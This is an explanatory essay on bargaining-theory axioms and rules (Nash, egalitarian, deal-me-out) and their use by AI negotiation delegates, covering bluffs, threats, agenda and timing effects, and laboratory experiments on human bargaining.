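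*Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2022) uses a weaker form of the axiom to derive Kalai's proportional rules, which keep the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio and include the egalitarian rule. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses related axioms to derive a larger family that also includes the Nash rule.

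In practice, concavity means that a delegate should bargain from the average of its possible alternatives. Both sides must then accept the same probabilities, but company 2 has an incentive to claim that its grant is almost certain.

Some principals care more about the worst case than the average. Bossert and Peters's *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1999) supposes that each party judges a rule by the smaller of the gains that party might make. It proves that an efficient rule meets this standard only if the two sides' gains never move in opposite directions when the disagreement point changes. The egalitarian rule meets the standard, but the Nash rule doesn't.

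I am not sure this standard is a good one for a delegate, because a better alternative to a deal shrinks the measured gain without making anyone poorer. Suppose one of the two companies will win an outside order that makes no deal worth 40 to it, and they bargain after the result. The Nash rule gives both companies 75 whoever wins, so the winner gains only 35 over no deal. The egalitarian rule gives the winner 85 and the loser 45, so each gains 45. The smallest gain is larger under the egalitarian rule, but each company receives 65 on average, compared with 75 under the Nash rule.

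Continuity is again the axiom that matters for honest mistakes. *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality* (Nakamura, 2023) also defines it for errors in the disagreement point. The Nash rule has this property when lotteries are available, so a delegate that slightly misjudges an alternative will do only slightly worse. This result doesn't cover a bluff that misstates the alternative by a large amount.

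### When nobody can check the alternatives

Van Damme and Lang show that there is little room for a procedure that rewards real alternatives and ignores false ones. In their model, both sides know all the possible agreements and know that some agreement beats no deal for both, but each side's no-deal payoff is private. If the frontier is a straight line and every combination of no-deal payoffs is possible, no procedure can at once give both sides a reason to report honestly, always reach an efficient agreement, and let a side's expected payoff depend on its no-deal payoff.

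Suppose the two sides' alternatives are unrelated. If talks always succeed and claiming a better alternative brings better terms, everyone will claim the better alternative. The theorem extends this to correlated alternatives, where one side's situation is some evidence about the other's. If the problem is also symmetric, each side must expect the equivalent of an even split.

A procedure can respond to claims about outside alternatives only if some talks fail. Suppose side 2 can get either 0 or 40 units elsewhere, with equal probability, and side 1 can get nothing. Side 1's delegate wants to give 70 units to a counterpart that can get 40 elsewhere and 50 to one that can't. To stop the second kind from claiming 40, the delegate must break off talks at least two times in seven when it hears that claim. A false claim then brings 70 × 5/7 = 50 units on average, no more than telling the truth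 would. Side 1 gets about 36 units on average. Offering everyone an even split, which both kinds of counterpart would accept, would have given it 50.

Equalising gains works especially badly here. When the two sides' alternatives are unrelated, a procedure that equalised their expected gains would end in no deal, except possibly when both sides had their worst alternatives.

*Getting to Yes*, the 1981 negotiation manual, advises negotiators to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Van Damme and Lang contrast this advice with their own result. In their setting, a better BATNA doesn't bring better terms, because the other side can't see it. A principal with a good alternative should therefore give the delegate evidence of it, such as a written quote.

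### Equal division and deal-me-out

The simplest rule that resists bluffs is *equal division*, which gives both sides the same payoff and ignores the disagreement point. But a side that can get 60 units elsewhere will refuse an equal share of 50. The *deal-me-out* rule, one of six that Navarro and Veszteg tested in the laboratory, fixes this by dividing equally unless one side would do better with no deal. In that case, that side gets exactly its no-deal payoff and the other gets the rest.

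| No-deal payoff that side 2 claims | Side 1 gets under Nash | Side 1 gets under deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |

Bluffs below 50 have no effect on a deal-me-out delegate. Above 50, each extra unit claimed takes a full unit from side 1, compared with half a unit under the Nash rule, but side 1 still loses less in total than under the Nash rule until the claim reaches 100.

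This protection leaves a principal with a strong real alternative worse off. If side 1 could get 40 units elsewhere, the Nash rule gives it 70 and deal-me-out gives it 50. If it could get 60, the Nash rule gives it 80 and deal-me-out gives it 60, which is no more than it would get by walking away. The loss is largest, at 25 units, when the alternative is worth exactly 50. If a developer's delegate serves many principals, using deal-me-out would transfer money from those with good alternatives to those without.

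Deal-me-out satisfies IIA and individual monotonicity but not scale invariance. It requires even more comparability between the two sides' payoffs than the egalitarian rule does, because equalizing payoffs requires a shared zero as well as a shared unit. Dividing a $100 refund provides both, but selling a bicycle doesn't, at least until the two sides agree on what they are dividing.

### Three meanings of "no deal"

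Suppose a bicycle is worth $300 to the buyer and $200 to the seller, who would otherwise keep it. The Nash rule sets the price at $250. Then a rival offers the seller $240. If the buyer's delegate treats $240 as the seller's new disagreement payoff, the price rises to $270.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, call this treatment of outside offers naive. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside offer affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. The seller expects $250 from continuing, so a threat to leave for $240 isn't credible and the price should stay at $250. If the rival offered $260, the buyer would have to match it, and the price would be $260 rather than $280. This is the reasoning behind deal-me-out, and their experiment supported the prediction.

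A delegate therefore has to separate three things that people call "no deal":

- The *status quo* is how matters stand while the sides are still talking.
- A *breakdown* is what follows if the talks collapse.
- An *outside offer* is something one side can take by choosing to leave.

These can coincide but often differ. In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes, disagreement leaves the old tariff in place but also ends the candidate's accession to the European Union, so a candidate that wants to join is worse off than under the status quo. The rival's $240 would belong in the disagreement point if the platform could cut off the talks at any moment and the seller would then sell to the rival.

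Treating outside offers as limits protects the buyer from an invented rival offer below $250, but not from a seller who exaggerates what keeping the bicycle is worth. If the seller claims that keeping it is worth $240 instead of $200, the price still rises to $270.

With three or more parties, some of them may also be able to leave together. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a version of the Nash rule that treats these joint exits as constraints and still subtracts each party's disagreement payoff from its payoff under the deal.

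### Gains and losses from a chosen reference point

The disagreement point is also easy to confuse with the status quo. Suppose a tenant pays $1,000 a month and the lease is ending. Without a renewal, the tenant would pay $1,200 for a similar flat, and the landlord could get $1,000 from someone else. The Nash rule sets the new rent at $1,100. The tenant would pay $100 a month more than before, but $100 less than without a deal.

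Both descriptions are true, and because the Nash rule is scale invariant, the new rent is $1,100 under either. But the delegate might mistakenly use the old rent as the disagreement point. It would then reject any increase as worse than no deal, and the tenant would pay $1,200 elsewhere. A landlord can cause the opposite mistake by talking about a "market rent" of $1,400, which makes $1,200 look like a saving even though it saves the tenant nothing compared with renting elsewhere. A later section covers the empirical question of whether gain and loss wording sways language models in practice.

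*Individual rationality and bargaining* (Diskin and Felsenthal 2007) argues that no rational player should accept less than the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient agreement, and that the Nash rule's reference point should be changed to reflect this. But the new reference point would depend on which options are listed. If a counterpart hides every split that gives side 1 more than 50 of the 100 units, the counterpart's lowest efficient payoff becomes 50. Measuring gains from there gives side 1 only 25 units, while the ordinary Nash rule would still have given it 50.

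### Chosen threats

A side can change the disagreement point as well as misreport it. In Nash's 1953 model, as Rong and Roy describe it, the players first announce their disagreement points and then make demands. If the demands are incompatible, the players must carry out their threats.

In the 100-unit problem, only the difference between the two no-deal payoffs matters, so a side can gain by threatening something that would hurt the other side more than itself. Suppose side 2 commits to a campaign of bad reviews if there is no deal, and side 1 would lose 20 units from it while side 2 would lose 5. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−20, −5), and side 2's share rises from 50 to 57.5. Equal division and deal-me-out both stay at 50/50, because under either rule side 2 gains nothing by pushing side 1's no-deal payoff further below 50.

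Between people, many such threats fail because nobody expects the threatener to carry out a threat that would hurt them too. AI agents may be better at committing themselves to follow through. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers agents that credibly tell each other their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. These agents may also commit beforehand to constraints on their bargaining. The model leaves out private information, so it covers real threats, not bluffs. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, looks for "kinder fallback points" that would make threats less rewarding, and presents the problem as open.

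I think a delegate should treat an alternative the counterpart would have had anyway differently from one the counterpart created to do harm. The formula doesn't make this distinction, so the designer has to add it.

### Which claims a delegate can verify

Some claims about no deal leave evidence that a delegate can examine.

| Claim | What the delegate can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
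| "I have another offer" | A written offer, its expiry date, confirmation from the rival | Whether the two goods are comparable |
| "The default terms will apply" | The contract, the platform's rules and fees | Whether anyone will enforce them |
| "I would rather keep it" | Prices of similar goods | What it is worth to this owner |
| "I will make you regret it" | Whether the counterpart has the means, and what it would cost | Whether it would go through with it |
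| The principal's own alternative | A fresh quote, with moving or switching costs included | Whether the quote will still be open |

The last row is worth checking first because the delegate can usually check it without the counterpart's help. A principal who overrates their alternative may walk away from a good deal.

Under deal-me-out, the delegate should ignore a claim that leaves no evidence if the claimed alternative is worth less than an equal share. If it is worth more, the delegate has to gamble on whether the claim is true. Suppose the counterpart says that it can get 60 of the 100 units elsewhere, and side 1 has no alternative. Matching the claim leaves side 1 with 40 units. Holding out for an even split brings 50 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. Matching is better on average only if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true. A delegate that is known to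 match such claims will attract more false ones, which will lower the chance that any one of them is true.

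## Splitting, bundling and timing: when the boundaries of the negotiation are chosen by someone

A delegate can have every score, option and fallback right and still lose points because of how the platform or the counterpart divided the talks. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) distinguishes three procedures, in which negotiators bundle all the issues into one package, discuss them in parallel but independently, or take them one after another.

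### Three ways to group the same issues

Suppose two firms share a workshop. Firm 1, which the delegate represents, values the weekday hours at 30 points in total and the weekend hours at 10. Firm 2 values them at 10 and 30. The firms can divide the hours in any proportion, and both get 0 without a deal.

If the firms negotiate weekday and weekend hours separately, the Nash rule splits each equally. Firm 1 gets 15 + 5 = 20 points and firm 2 gets 5 + 15 = 20. If they negotiate both together, firm 1 takes all the weekday hours, firm 2 takes all the weekend hours, and each gets 30. The extra points come from trading weekday hours for weekend hours, which the firms can't do in separate talks.

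The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same totals. The egalitarian rule does worse in separate talks. When the firms negotiate weekday hours alone, equal gains means 7.5 points each, so firm 1 gets only a quarter of the hours it wants most. Firm 2 likewise gets only a quarter of the weekend hours, and each firm ends up with 15 points.

Bundling more issues does not always help both sides. Suppose the firms also share a van, worth 20 points to firm 1 and 10 to firm 2. The table gives firm 1's total first. The last two columns show the Perles–Maschler rule, explained below, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the scores.

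| Grouping | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Perles–Maschler | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate talks | 30 / 25 | 30 / 25 | 22 / 22 | 30 / 25 | 50 / 30 |
| All hours together, van apart | 40 / 35 | 40 / 35 | 37 / 37 | 40 / 35 | 50 / 30 |
| One package | 50 / 30 | 41 / 34 | 37 / 37 | 40 / 35 | 50 / 30 |

Under the Nash rule, firm 2 loses 5 points if the van is included in the package. When the firms negotiate over the van separately, each gets half of it. In a single package, giving firm 2's half to firm 1 raises firm 1's total by 25% and lowers firm 2's by 14%, so the product of their gains rises. Firm 1's delegate should therefore ask for a single package, and firm 2's should try to keep the van separate.

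### Superadditivity

*Superadditivity* requires that merging two sets of talks never leave either side worse off. If S and T are the feasible sets of two problems, S + T contains every pair of totals that the sides can reach by choosing one agreement from each. With disagreement points d and e, the axiom requires for each side i that

Fᵢ(S + T, d + e) ≥ Fᵢ(S, d) + Fᵢ(T, e)

*The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (Perles and Maschler, 1981) derives a rule that combines this property with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. As Kıbrıs describes it, two points start at opposite ends of the efficient frontier and move towards each other. At each step, one side's gain multiplied by the other's loss is the same for both points. The agreement is where they meet.

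In the three-issue package, the frontier runs from 0/50 through 30/40 and 50/30 to 60/0. The outer stretches correspond to the weekend and weekday hours. Both have a product of 30 × 10 = 300, so the two points cross them at the same time, then meet halfway along the stretch for the van, at 40/35. Firm 2 gets the same as it would if the van were negotiated separately.

The rule violates IIA and even restricted monotonicity, the weakest of the monotonicity axioms. It also doesn't extend easily to larger groups, since *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) shows that its axioms conflict when there are three parties. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, the rule has played no role in recent work.

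The egalitarian rule is superadditive too. If both sides gain equally in each of two deals, they gain equally from the two together, so the best equal-gain agreement on the package can't be worse for either side than making the two deals separately. But the rule has this property only by giving up scale invariance.

### Provisional deals

Kalai's 1977 paper on the egalitarian rule uses a different condition, *step-by-step negotiation*. O’Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, explain that the sides first bargain over a smaller feasible set S, then use that agreement as the disagreement point for the full set T. The final agreement must be the same as if they had skipped the first step:

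F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d))

Suppose two companies will divide 100 units from a joint product, and company 1 proposes a trial first. The trial could be worth up to 60 units to company 1 or up to 20 to company 2, and the companies can choose any point on the straight line between those outcomes. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, company 1 gets 30 units from the trial and company 2 gets 10. If the trial's terms continue until the companies agree on something else, 30/10 becomes the new disagreement point, and the final split moves from 50/50 to 60/40. Under the egalitarian rule, the trial split is 15/15 and the final split is 50/50, the same as without a trial.

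Neither side will accept a final deal worse than the provisional one. So if the provisional deal must not affect the final one, the full problem has to give each side at least as much as any smaller problem would. This is strong monotonicity, which, as before, leads to the egalitarian rule and requires giving up scale invariance.

Step-by-step negotiation protects a delegate only if the sides can revise the first deal. In the workshop example, the egalitarian rule first gives each firm 7.5 points for the weekday hours. Each firm ends up with 30 points if they can reopen that deal when they discuss the weekend, but only 15 if they can't.

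### When nothing takes effect until everything is settled

Negotiators can also settle the issues one at a time but carry out nothing until all are settled. In *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, Ponsati and Watson (1997) define *agenda independence* as the requirement that this procedure lead to the same outcome as bargaining over everything at once. They prove that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak monotonicity condition designed for several issues.

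Suppose the firms have agreed that firm 1 gets all the weekday hours. If that agreement takes effect only once they also settle the weekend, failure in the weekend talks still leaves both firms with 0. The Nash rule then gives firm 2 all the weekend hours, and each firm gets 30 points. If the weekday agreement takes effect immediately, firm 1 already has its 30 points when the weekend talks begin. The rule then splits the weekend hours equally, so firm 1 ends with 35 points and firm 2 with 15. Firm 2's delegate loses 15 points by letting a reasonable concession take effect before the weekend is settled.

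Ponsati and Watson present their theorem as a new way to understand IIA. Settling the weekday hours removes some packages from the list but keeps 30/30 available, so a rule that satisfies IIA still selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to 32/24, because firm 2 can no longer get more than 30 while firm 1 could still get 40.

Agenda independence covers only this one way of holding sequential talks. Ponsati and Watson identify four procedures for bargaining over several issues, and show that only the utilitarian rule with equal weights is efficient and symmetric and gives the same outcome under all four. This fits the last column of the table, which is the same in every row. To make the outcome fully independent of the agenda, a delegate therefore has to maximize the sum of the two sides' scores, which makes it vulnerable to a counterpart that inflates its own.

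### How the order of issues changes the outcome

Whoever sets the agenda can gain an advantage even when the sides may revise the deal. O'Neill and colleagues study talks in which the issues arrive gradually. Each interim agreement covers everything raised so far and serves as the disagreement point for the next. As the steps become very small, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules follow the same path, which doesn't depend on the units of the scores or even on how they curve. Shapley showed that no reasonable rule can achieve this independence for a single two-party problem over money. It is possible with gradual talks, but the path then depends on the agenda.

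Suppose the firms discuss weekday hours first and provisionally split them evenly, which is worth 15 to firm 1 and 5 to firm 2. They then negotiate the weekend hours in small portions. Firm 2 keeps each portion and gives firm 1 weekday hours in exchange, which are worth three times as much to firm 1 as to firm 2. By the time they have allocated a third of the weekend hours, firm 1 has all the weekday hours, and the totals are 30 for firm 1 and 10 for firm 2. Firm 2 has no weekday hours left to offer, so the firms halve the rest of the weekend hours and finish with about 33 for firm 1 and 20 for firm 2.

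The totals are 20/33 if they begin with the weekend and 30/30 if they open both issues at the same rate. The paper's theorem excludes frontiers with a corner, like this one, but the steps can be worked out directly. All three outcomes are efficient, so a delegate that only looks for wasted gains won't notice that its principal lost 10 points because of the order.

Interim agreements are less of a concern when the full range of outcomes is available from the start and both sides look ahead. *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements* (2024) models such sides reaching a series of improvements on the status quo, and the result approaches the outcome under the Nash rule as the obstacles to bargaining disappear.

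### Agreeing before or after the news

The same arithmetic applies to a choice between signing now and waiting. Suppose the firms will share one day in the workshop, and one of them, with equal chance for each, will receive an order. The day is worth 30 points to the firm with the order and 10 to the other.

If the firms wait to see which order arrives, the Nash rule splits the day equally either way. Each firm gets 15 points half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 10. If they sign now, they can agree to give the whole day to the firm with the order, which gives each an average of 15. Waiting rules out this swap, as separate talks did. The averages are half the earlier 20 and 30 because each of the two issues is now a possible outcome with a 50% chance.

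Payoffs often represent expectations about uncertain events, so the feasible set changes as the uncertainty resolves, and one side may prefer to delay agreement. Perles and Maschler developed their rule with this problem in mind. Under it, both sides always prefer to agree immediately.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers two requirements. *Linearity* means that deciding before the news arrives gives each side exactly the average of what it would get by waiting. Only utilitarian rules, which here may weight the two sides' scores differently, are both linear and efficient. *Concavity* is weaker and requires only that neither side do worse on average by deciding early. Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, efficiency and IIA together.

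Both rules give up scale invariance. The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point, as Kıbrıs notes, so unless the designer restricts its choices, it may pick a deal that one side should refuse.

The Nash rule satisfies IIA but not concavity. Suppose the firms are equally likely to have the workshop to share or only the van. Under the Nash rule, deciding afterwards gives average payoffs of 20 to Firm 1 and 17.5 to Firm 2, while deciding now gives 25 and 15. Firm 2's delegate should therefore stall, even though the total is larger if they sign now. The uncertainty here is about what there will be to divide, whereas in the grant example from the previous section only the outcome of no deal was uncertain.

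A designer who wants to keep scale invariance can use the relative utilitarian rule. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives it by replacing IIA with a weak form of linearity and keeping Nash's other three axioms. The rule is still vulnerable to misstated best options.

An early agreement is also valuable only if both sides keep it. Suppose firm 2 takes the whole day when its own order arrives, but insists on an even split when firm 1's order arrives. Firm 1 then averages 7.5 points, less than the 10 it would have got by waiting. A delegate should sign such a contract only if somebody can enforce it after both firms learn whose order has arrived.

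Signing early is different from committing early to a demand. *Preemption or Wait and See?* models two parties who can each fix a demand before they know how much there is to share. Committing is best when the uncertainty is small, but the talks break down if the two demands add up to more than is available.

### When the counterpart offers a partial deal first

Fatima and colleagues analysed software agents that take turns making offers under a deadline, while the value of an agreement shrinks over time. They found that negotiating all the issues as a package was the best procedure for each agent and the only one that always led to an efficient outcome, even when the agents didn't know each other's preferences. It can require more computation, but it need not take longer to reach agreement than parallel talks.

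The best procedure for both sides can still benefit one of them much more. Suppose firm 1 makes the first offer, firm 2 can make one counteroffer, and everything loses half its value between the two offers. In separate talks, each firm gets 20 points. With a package, firm 2 could reject the offer and demand everything, which by then would be worth 20 points to it. Firm 1 therefore offers it two thirds of the weekend hours, worth 20 points, and keeps the rest of the workshop, worth about 33. Firm 2 gains nothing from the bundling, so under a short deadline a delegate should try to be the one that proposes the package.

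A partial deal does no harm if both sides value the issues in the same proportions. For example, if firm 2 valued weekday and weekend hours at 15 and 5, the Nash rule would give 20/10 whether or not the firms bundled them. The delegate can test whether the proportions match, without knowing the counterpart's scores, by offering some of one issue in return for some of the other before settling either. If both sides would accept a swap, settling one issue first would have prevented it.

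This test assumes the issues are independent. If firm 1 can use its weekday hours only when it also has the van, the delegate can't tell what a deal on the hours is worth until it knows who gets the van.

When the test reveals a possible swap, the delegate can ask for a package, or accept the partial deal on condition that nothing takes effect until the rest is settled. It can also settle only part of an issue. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) models two parties who can settle one issue now but another only later, and who each care more about a different one. If they can't settle the first issue in part, they may put it off entirely. When partial agreements are possible, they always settle at least some of it now, and may leave the rest until the second issue arrives. Firm 1's delegate could likewise agree on some weekday hours and keep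 the others to trade.

A final partial deal can still be worth taking if the larger talks might collapse. Separate talks give firm 1 a total of 20 points, and the package gives it 30. If the separate talks are certain to succeed and firm 1 gets nothing when the package fails, the package is better on average only when its chance of failure is below one third.

A package's good total can hide a bad term. Suppose firm 2 offers the 30/30 package with an automatic renewal clause that lowers firm 1's payoff by 8 points and raises firm 2's by 2. Firm 1 would still get 22, more than it would get from separate talks, so a delegate that compares only totals would accept.

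The delegate should instead ask what firm 2 would take to remove the clause. A fifth of the weekday hours is worth 2 points to firm 2, the same as the clause, but firm 1 would lose only 6 points by giving them up. If firm 2 accepted those hours in exchange for removing the clause, it would still have 32 points and firm 1 would have 24. If the clause took only 4 points from firm 1, the delegate should leave it in, because firm 1 would lose more by giving up the hours. If firm 2 turns down slightly more than a fifth of the weekday hours, the clause is probably worth more to it than it has admitted.

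## What people's agreements obey in experiments

An AI delegate bargains for one person and often against another, so it helps to know which axioms people's agreements obey. An experiment by Navarro and Veszteg is an unusually broad test of this. Its 210 participants, 102 in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, played farmers bargaining over how to divide hens, with a new anonymous partner each round. Every egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. Both farmers knew how productive the other's hens were, what tax the other paid and how many hens the other would keep if talks failed. An on-screen calculator showed what each would earn from any division.

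### Twelve ways to divide 150 hens

The table sorts the 12 rounds by the farms' productivity, fallbacks and taxes. The tax took 66% of one farmer's earnings above a limit. Each percentage is the share of a round's agreements that divided all the hens so that both farmers earned the same.

| Eggs per hen | Hens kept without a deal | No tax | Tax starts at or above equal earnings | Tax starts below equal earnings |
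|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30 and 30 | 88% | 93% | |
| 1 and 2 | 30 and 30 | 64% | 52% | |
| 1 and 2 | 60 and 60 | | 44% | |
| 1 and 2 | 90 and 30 | 58% | 60% | 13% |
| 1 and 2 | 30 and 90 | 24% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 and 1 | 30 and 90 | 18% | | |

The first round tests symmetry, because the two farms are identical. Of the 105 pairs, 90 took 75 hens each and four more shared a smaller number equally. Across all rounds, about 86% of pairs reached a deal, and 99% of those deals used all 150 hens, as efficiency requires.

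Comparing the first two rows without a tax tests scale invariance. If one farmer's hens start laying two eggs instead of one, only the unit of that farmer's earnings changes, so under this axiom each farmer should still get 75 hens. Only 15 of the 92 agreements split the hens this way. In 59, the farmer with the better hens took 50 and the other took 100, so that both earned 100. Across all the rounds, an extra egg per hen reduced a farmer's share by about 16 hens.

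The tax tests IIA because it always started at the amount the Nash rule would give the taxed farmer, so it made only larger shares less attractive. Each farmer still got 75 hens in 80 of the 86 agreements reached when one of two otherwise identical farmers paid tax on earnings above 75. No pair agreed on the 66 hens that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given the taxed farmer. Four pairs of rounds allow this kind of comparison, and average earnings changed significantly in only one of them, for one of the two roles in Paris.

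In the last column, the tax started low enough that the farmers could no longer earn 100 each, which removed the agreement many pairs would have chosen. As a result, the taxed farmer earned about 11 less and the other about 10 more. These changes are in the direction individual monotonicity requires, although one of the two comparisons showed no significant change in Paris.

Equal division satisfies both IIA and monotonicity, so a pair that just wants equal earnings will pass tests of both without having any view about irrelevant options. This affects how to interpret the decoy experiments below.

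### Equal earnings at a loss

In five rounds, equal earnings would have paid one farmer less than no deal. Some pairs agreed to such an outcome anyway, which Kalai and Smorodinsky thought two bargainers could never do.

| Favoured farmer's earnings without a deal | Earnings from an equal deal | Loss | Agreements that paid someone less than no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 17% | 21% |
| 120 | 100 | 17% | 53% |
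| 180 | 100 | 44% | 52% |
| 180, with a tax on the favoured farmer | 100 | 44% | 37% |
| 180, with a tax on the other farmer | 69 | 62% | 18% |

No pair chose equal earnings in the last row, where the favoured farmer would have lost the most. Over all 12 rounds, 15% of agreements paid someone less than they would have earned with no deal.

In just over half of these agreements, the farmer with the worse fallback opened by proposing equal earnings and then refused anything lower. The same stance also caused talks to fail. In 64% of the pairs that reached no agreement, the farmer with the worse fallback refused to earn less than their partner, even when the partner's first offer would have left them better off than no deal.

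Fallbacks also affected people's agreements less than the standard rules predict. On a straight-line frontier, each extra hen a farmer would keep without a deal raises the farmer's share by half a hen under the Nash rule. In the ordinary rounds, it raised the share by less than a tenth of a hen. The effect rose to about 0.3 hens in rounds where equal earnings conflicted with someone's fallback, close to the 0.35 that Navarro and Veszteg cite from earlier work by Anbarci and Feltovich. A delegate with a strong fallback should therefore expect a human counterpart to concede less for it than the standard rules predict.

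The Nash rule also guarantees each side at least half of the most it could earn in any deal the other would accept, and some agreements gave one side less. In the round where both fallbacks were 30 hens, the farmer with two eggs per hen could earn up to 240, so that farmer should have earned at least 120. Only a third of agreements met this standard, because most pairs settled on 100 each.

### Which rule comes closest

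Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six rules, including a proportional rule that divides earnings in the same ratio as the no-deal payoffs. The table shows how far each rule's predictions were from the agreements on average, and how often they matched exactly.

| Rule | Average distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
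| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 46% |
| Proportional | 23.0 | 19% |

Equal division has the most exact matches but the second-worst average distance, because pairs that didn't divide equally often agreed on terms far from an equal split. Deal-me-out never gives anyone less than they would get without a deal, so it avoids the largest errors. But about half of the agreements matched neither rule, so a delegate that assumed every human counterpart followed deal-me-out would often be wrong about the exact terms.

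The researchers repeated the experiment with another 84 participants, replacing hens and taxes with tokens and exchange rates. The same axioms held, the same ones failed, and deal-me-out again came closest on average.

### What each side knows about the other's money

The farmers could equalise their earnings only because they knew what the other side earned. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews two earlier experiments that show how much this knowledge matters.

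In the first experiment, from the mid-1970s, Nydegger and Owen seated pairs of students face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it evenly. Another ten pairs also split it evenly, as IIA requires, when one person could receive no more than 60 cents. A third group of ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one person and two cents to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first person and 20 to the second, so each person earned 40 cents. The Nash rule would have given each person 30 chips.

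This design treats money as a preference score, although people differ in their attitudes to risk. Roth and Malouf avoided this problem in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Someone with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own cash prize and otherwise won nothing. Because there are only two possible results, the chance of winning can serve as a person's score whatever their attitude to risk. A scale-invariant rule should therefore divide the tickets the same way regardless of the size of each person's prize.

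Some pairs knew both prizes, while in other pairs each person knew only their own. Assuming that the pairs used all the tickets, the average differences that Roth and Malouf report imply these divisions:

| Prizes | Limit on second player's tickets | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 51 / 49 | 49 / 51 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 67 / 33 | 49 / 51 |
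| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 61 / 39 | 51 / 49 |

When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about two thirds of the tickets. Equal expected winnings would have required three quarters. When each player knew only their own prize, the division stayed close to even. The samples were small (11 pairs and 8 pairs, respectively), but the difference between the groups was large.

In the theory's terms, both groups faced the same bargaining problem, so no bargaining rule can explain why the players with the $3.75 prize got 33% of the tickets in one group and 51% in the other.

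Roth and Malouf suggested that people who can't see each other's money divide whatever they are bargaining over equally. In the 1979 games they were bargaining over tickets, and an equal division happened to agree with the Nash rule, so the results may not show that people obey scale invariance when they can't compare earnings. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment found systematic violations of scale invariance even when each player had only partial information.

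The 1979 design couldn't show whose knowledge mattered, because either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. A delegate faces this question whenever it decides whether to reveal what a deal is worth to its principal. Revealing both amounts invites a demand for equal earnings if the principal has more at stake than the counterpart, but the delegate may want to reveal them if the principal has less at stake.

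### Adding a third contract

Galeotti and colleagues tested IIA in a first experiment where 272 participants bargained over 22 lists of two or three contracts, with 136 pairs per list. Each contract gave each side a set number of points. Each pair had two minutes to chat and click on the same contract, and earned nothing if they failed.

The researchers looked for two effects known from shopping and other individual choices. In the *compromise effect*, people choose an option more often when adding an extreme alternative puts that option in the middle. In the *attraction effect*, people choose an option more often when the added alternative is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. Fallback bargaining predicts both effects in every such game, while IIA rules out both.

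The table shows how often pairs agreed on the second of the two original contracts, before and after the addition. The second experiment had up to 128 pairs per list.

| Original contracts | Added contract | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60) and (60, 40) | (80, 20) | 46% → 55% | 46% → 54% |
| (40, 60) and (60, 40) | (50, 30) | 46% → 52% | 46% → 52% |
| (40, 120) and (65, 55) | (120, 40) | 75% → 87.5% | 72% → 81% |
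| (40, 120) and (65, 55) | (155, 5) | | 72% → 87% |
| (40, 120) and (65, 55) | (55, 45) | 75% → 88% | 72% → 89% |
| (40, 120) and (60, 60) | (120, 40) | 92% → 91% | 88% → 90% |
| (40, 120) and (50, 50) | (120, 40) | | 69% → 77% |

The first row shows a compromise effect. Two mirror-image contracts were equally popular until the researchers added (80, 20), which made (60, 40) the middle option. Pairs almost never chose (80, 20). The attraction effect in the second row was weaker and not statistically significant in either experiment.

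Neither effect was visible when the list contained a generous equal contract. When the list included (40, 120) and (80, 80), 98% of pairs chose (80, 80), which is both equal and efficient, and decoys meant to favor (40, 120) had almost no effect. When (60, 60) replaced (80, 80), pairs still chose the equal contract 92% of the time, although the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick (40, 120). Adding (155, 5) makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule pick (60, 60) instead, but pairs chose that contract about as often as before (91%).

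Decoys had more room to increase support for an option when its split was slightly unequal. Support fell from 92% to 75% when the researchers replaced (60, 60) with (65, 55), and adding the decoy (55, 45) then raised it to about 88%. The decoy also had to be unequal. When the researchers added (50, 50) instead, 14% of pairs chose it, and support for (65, 55) did not rise.

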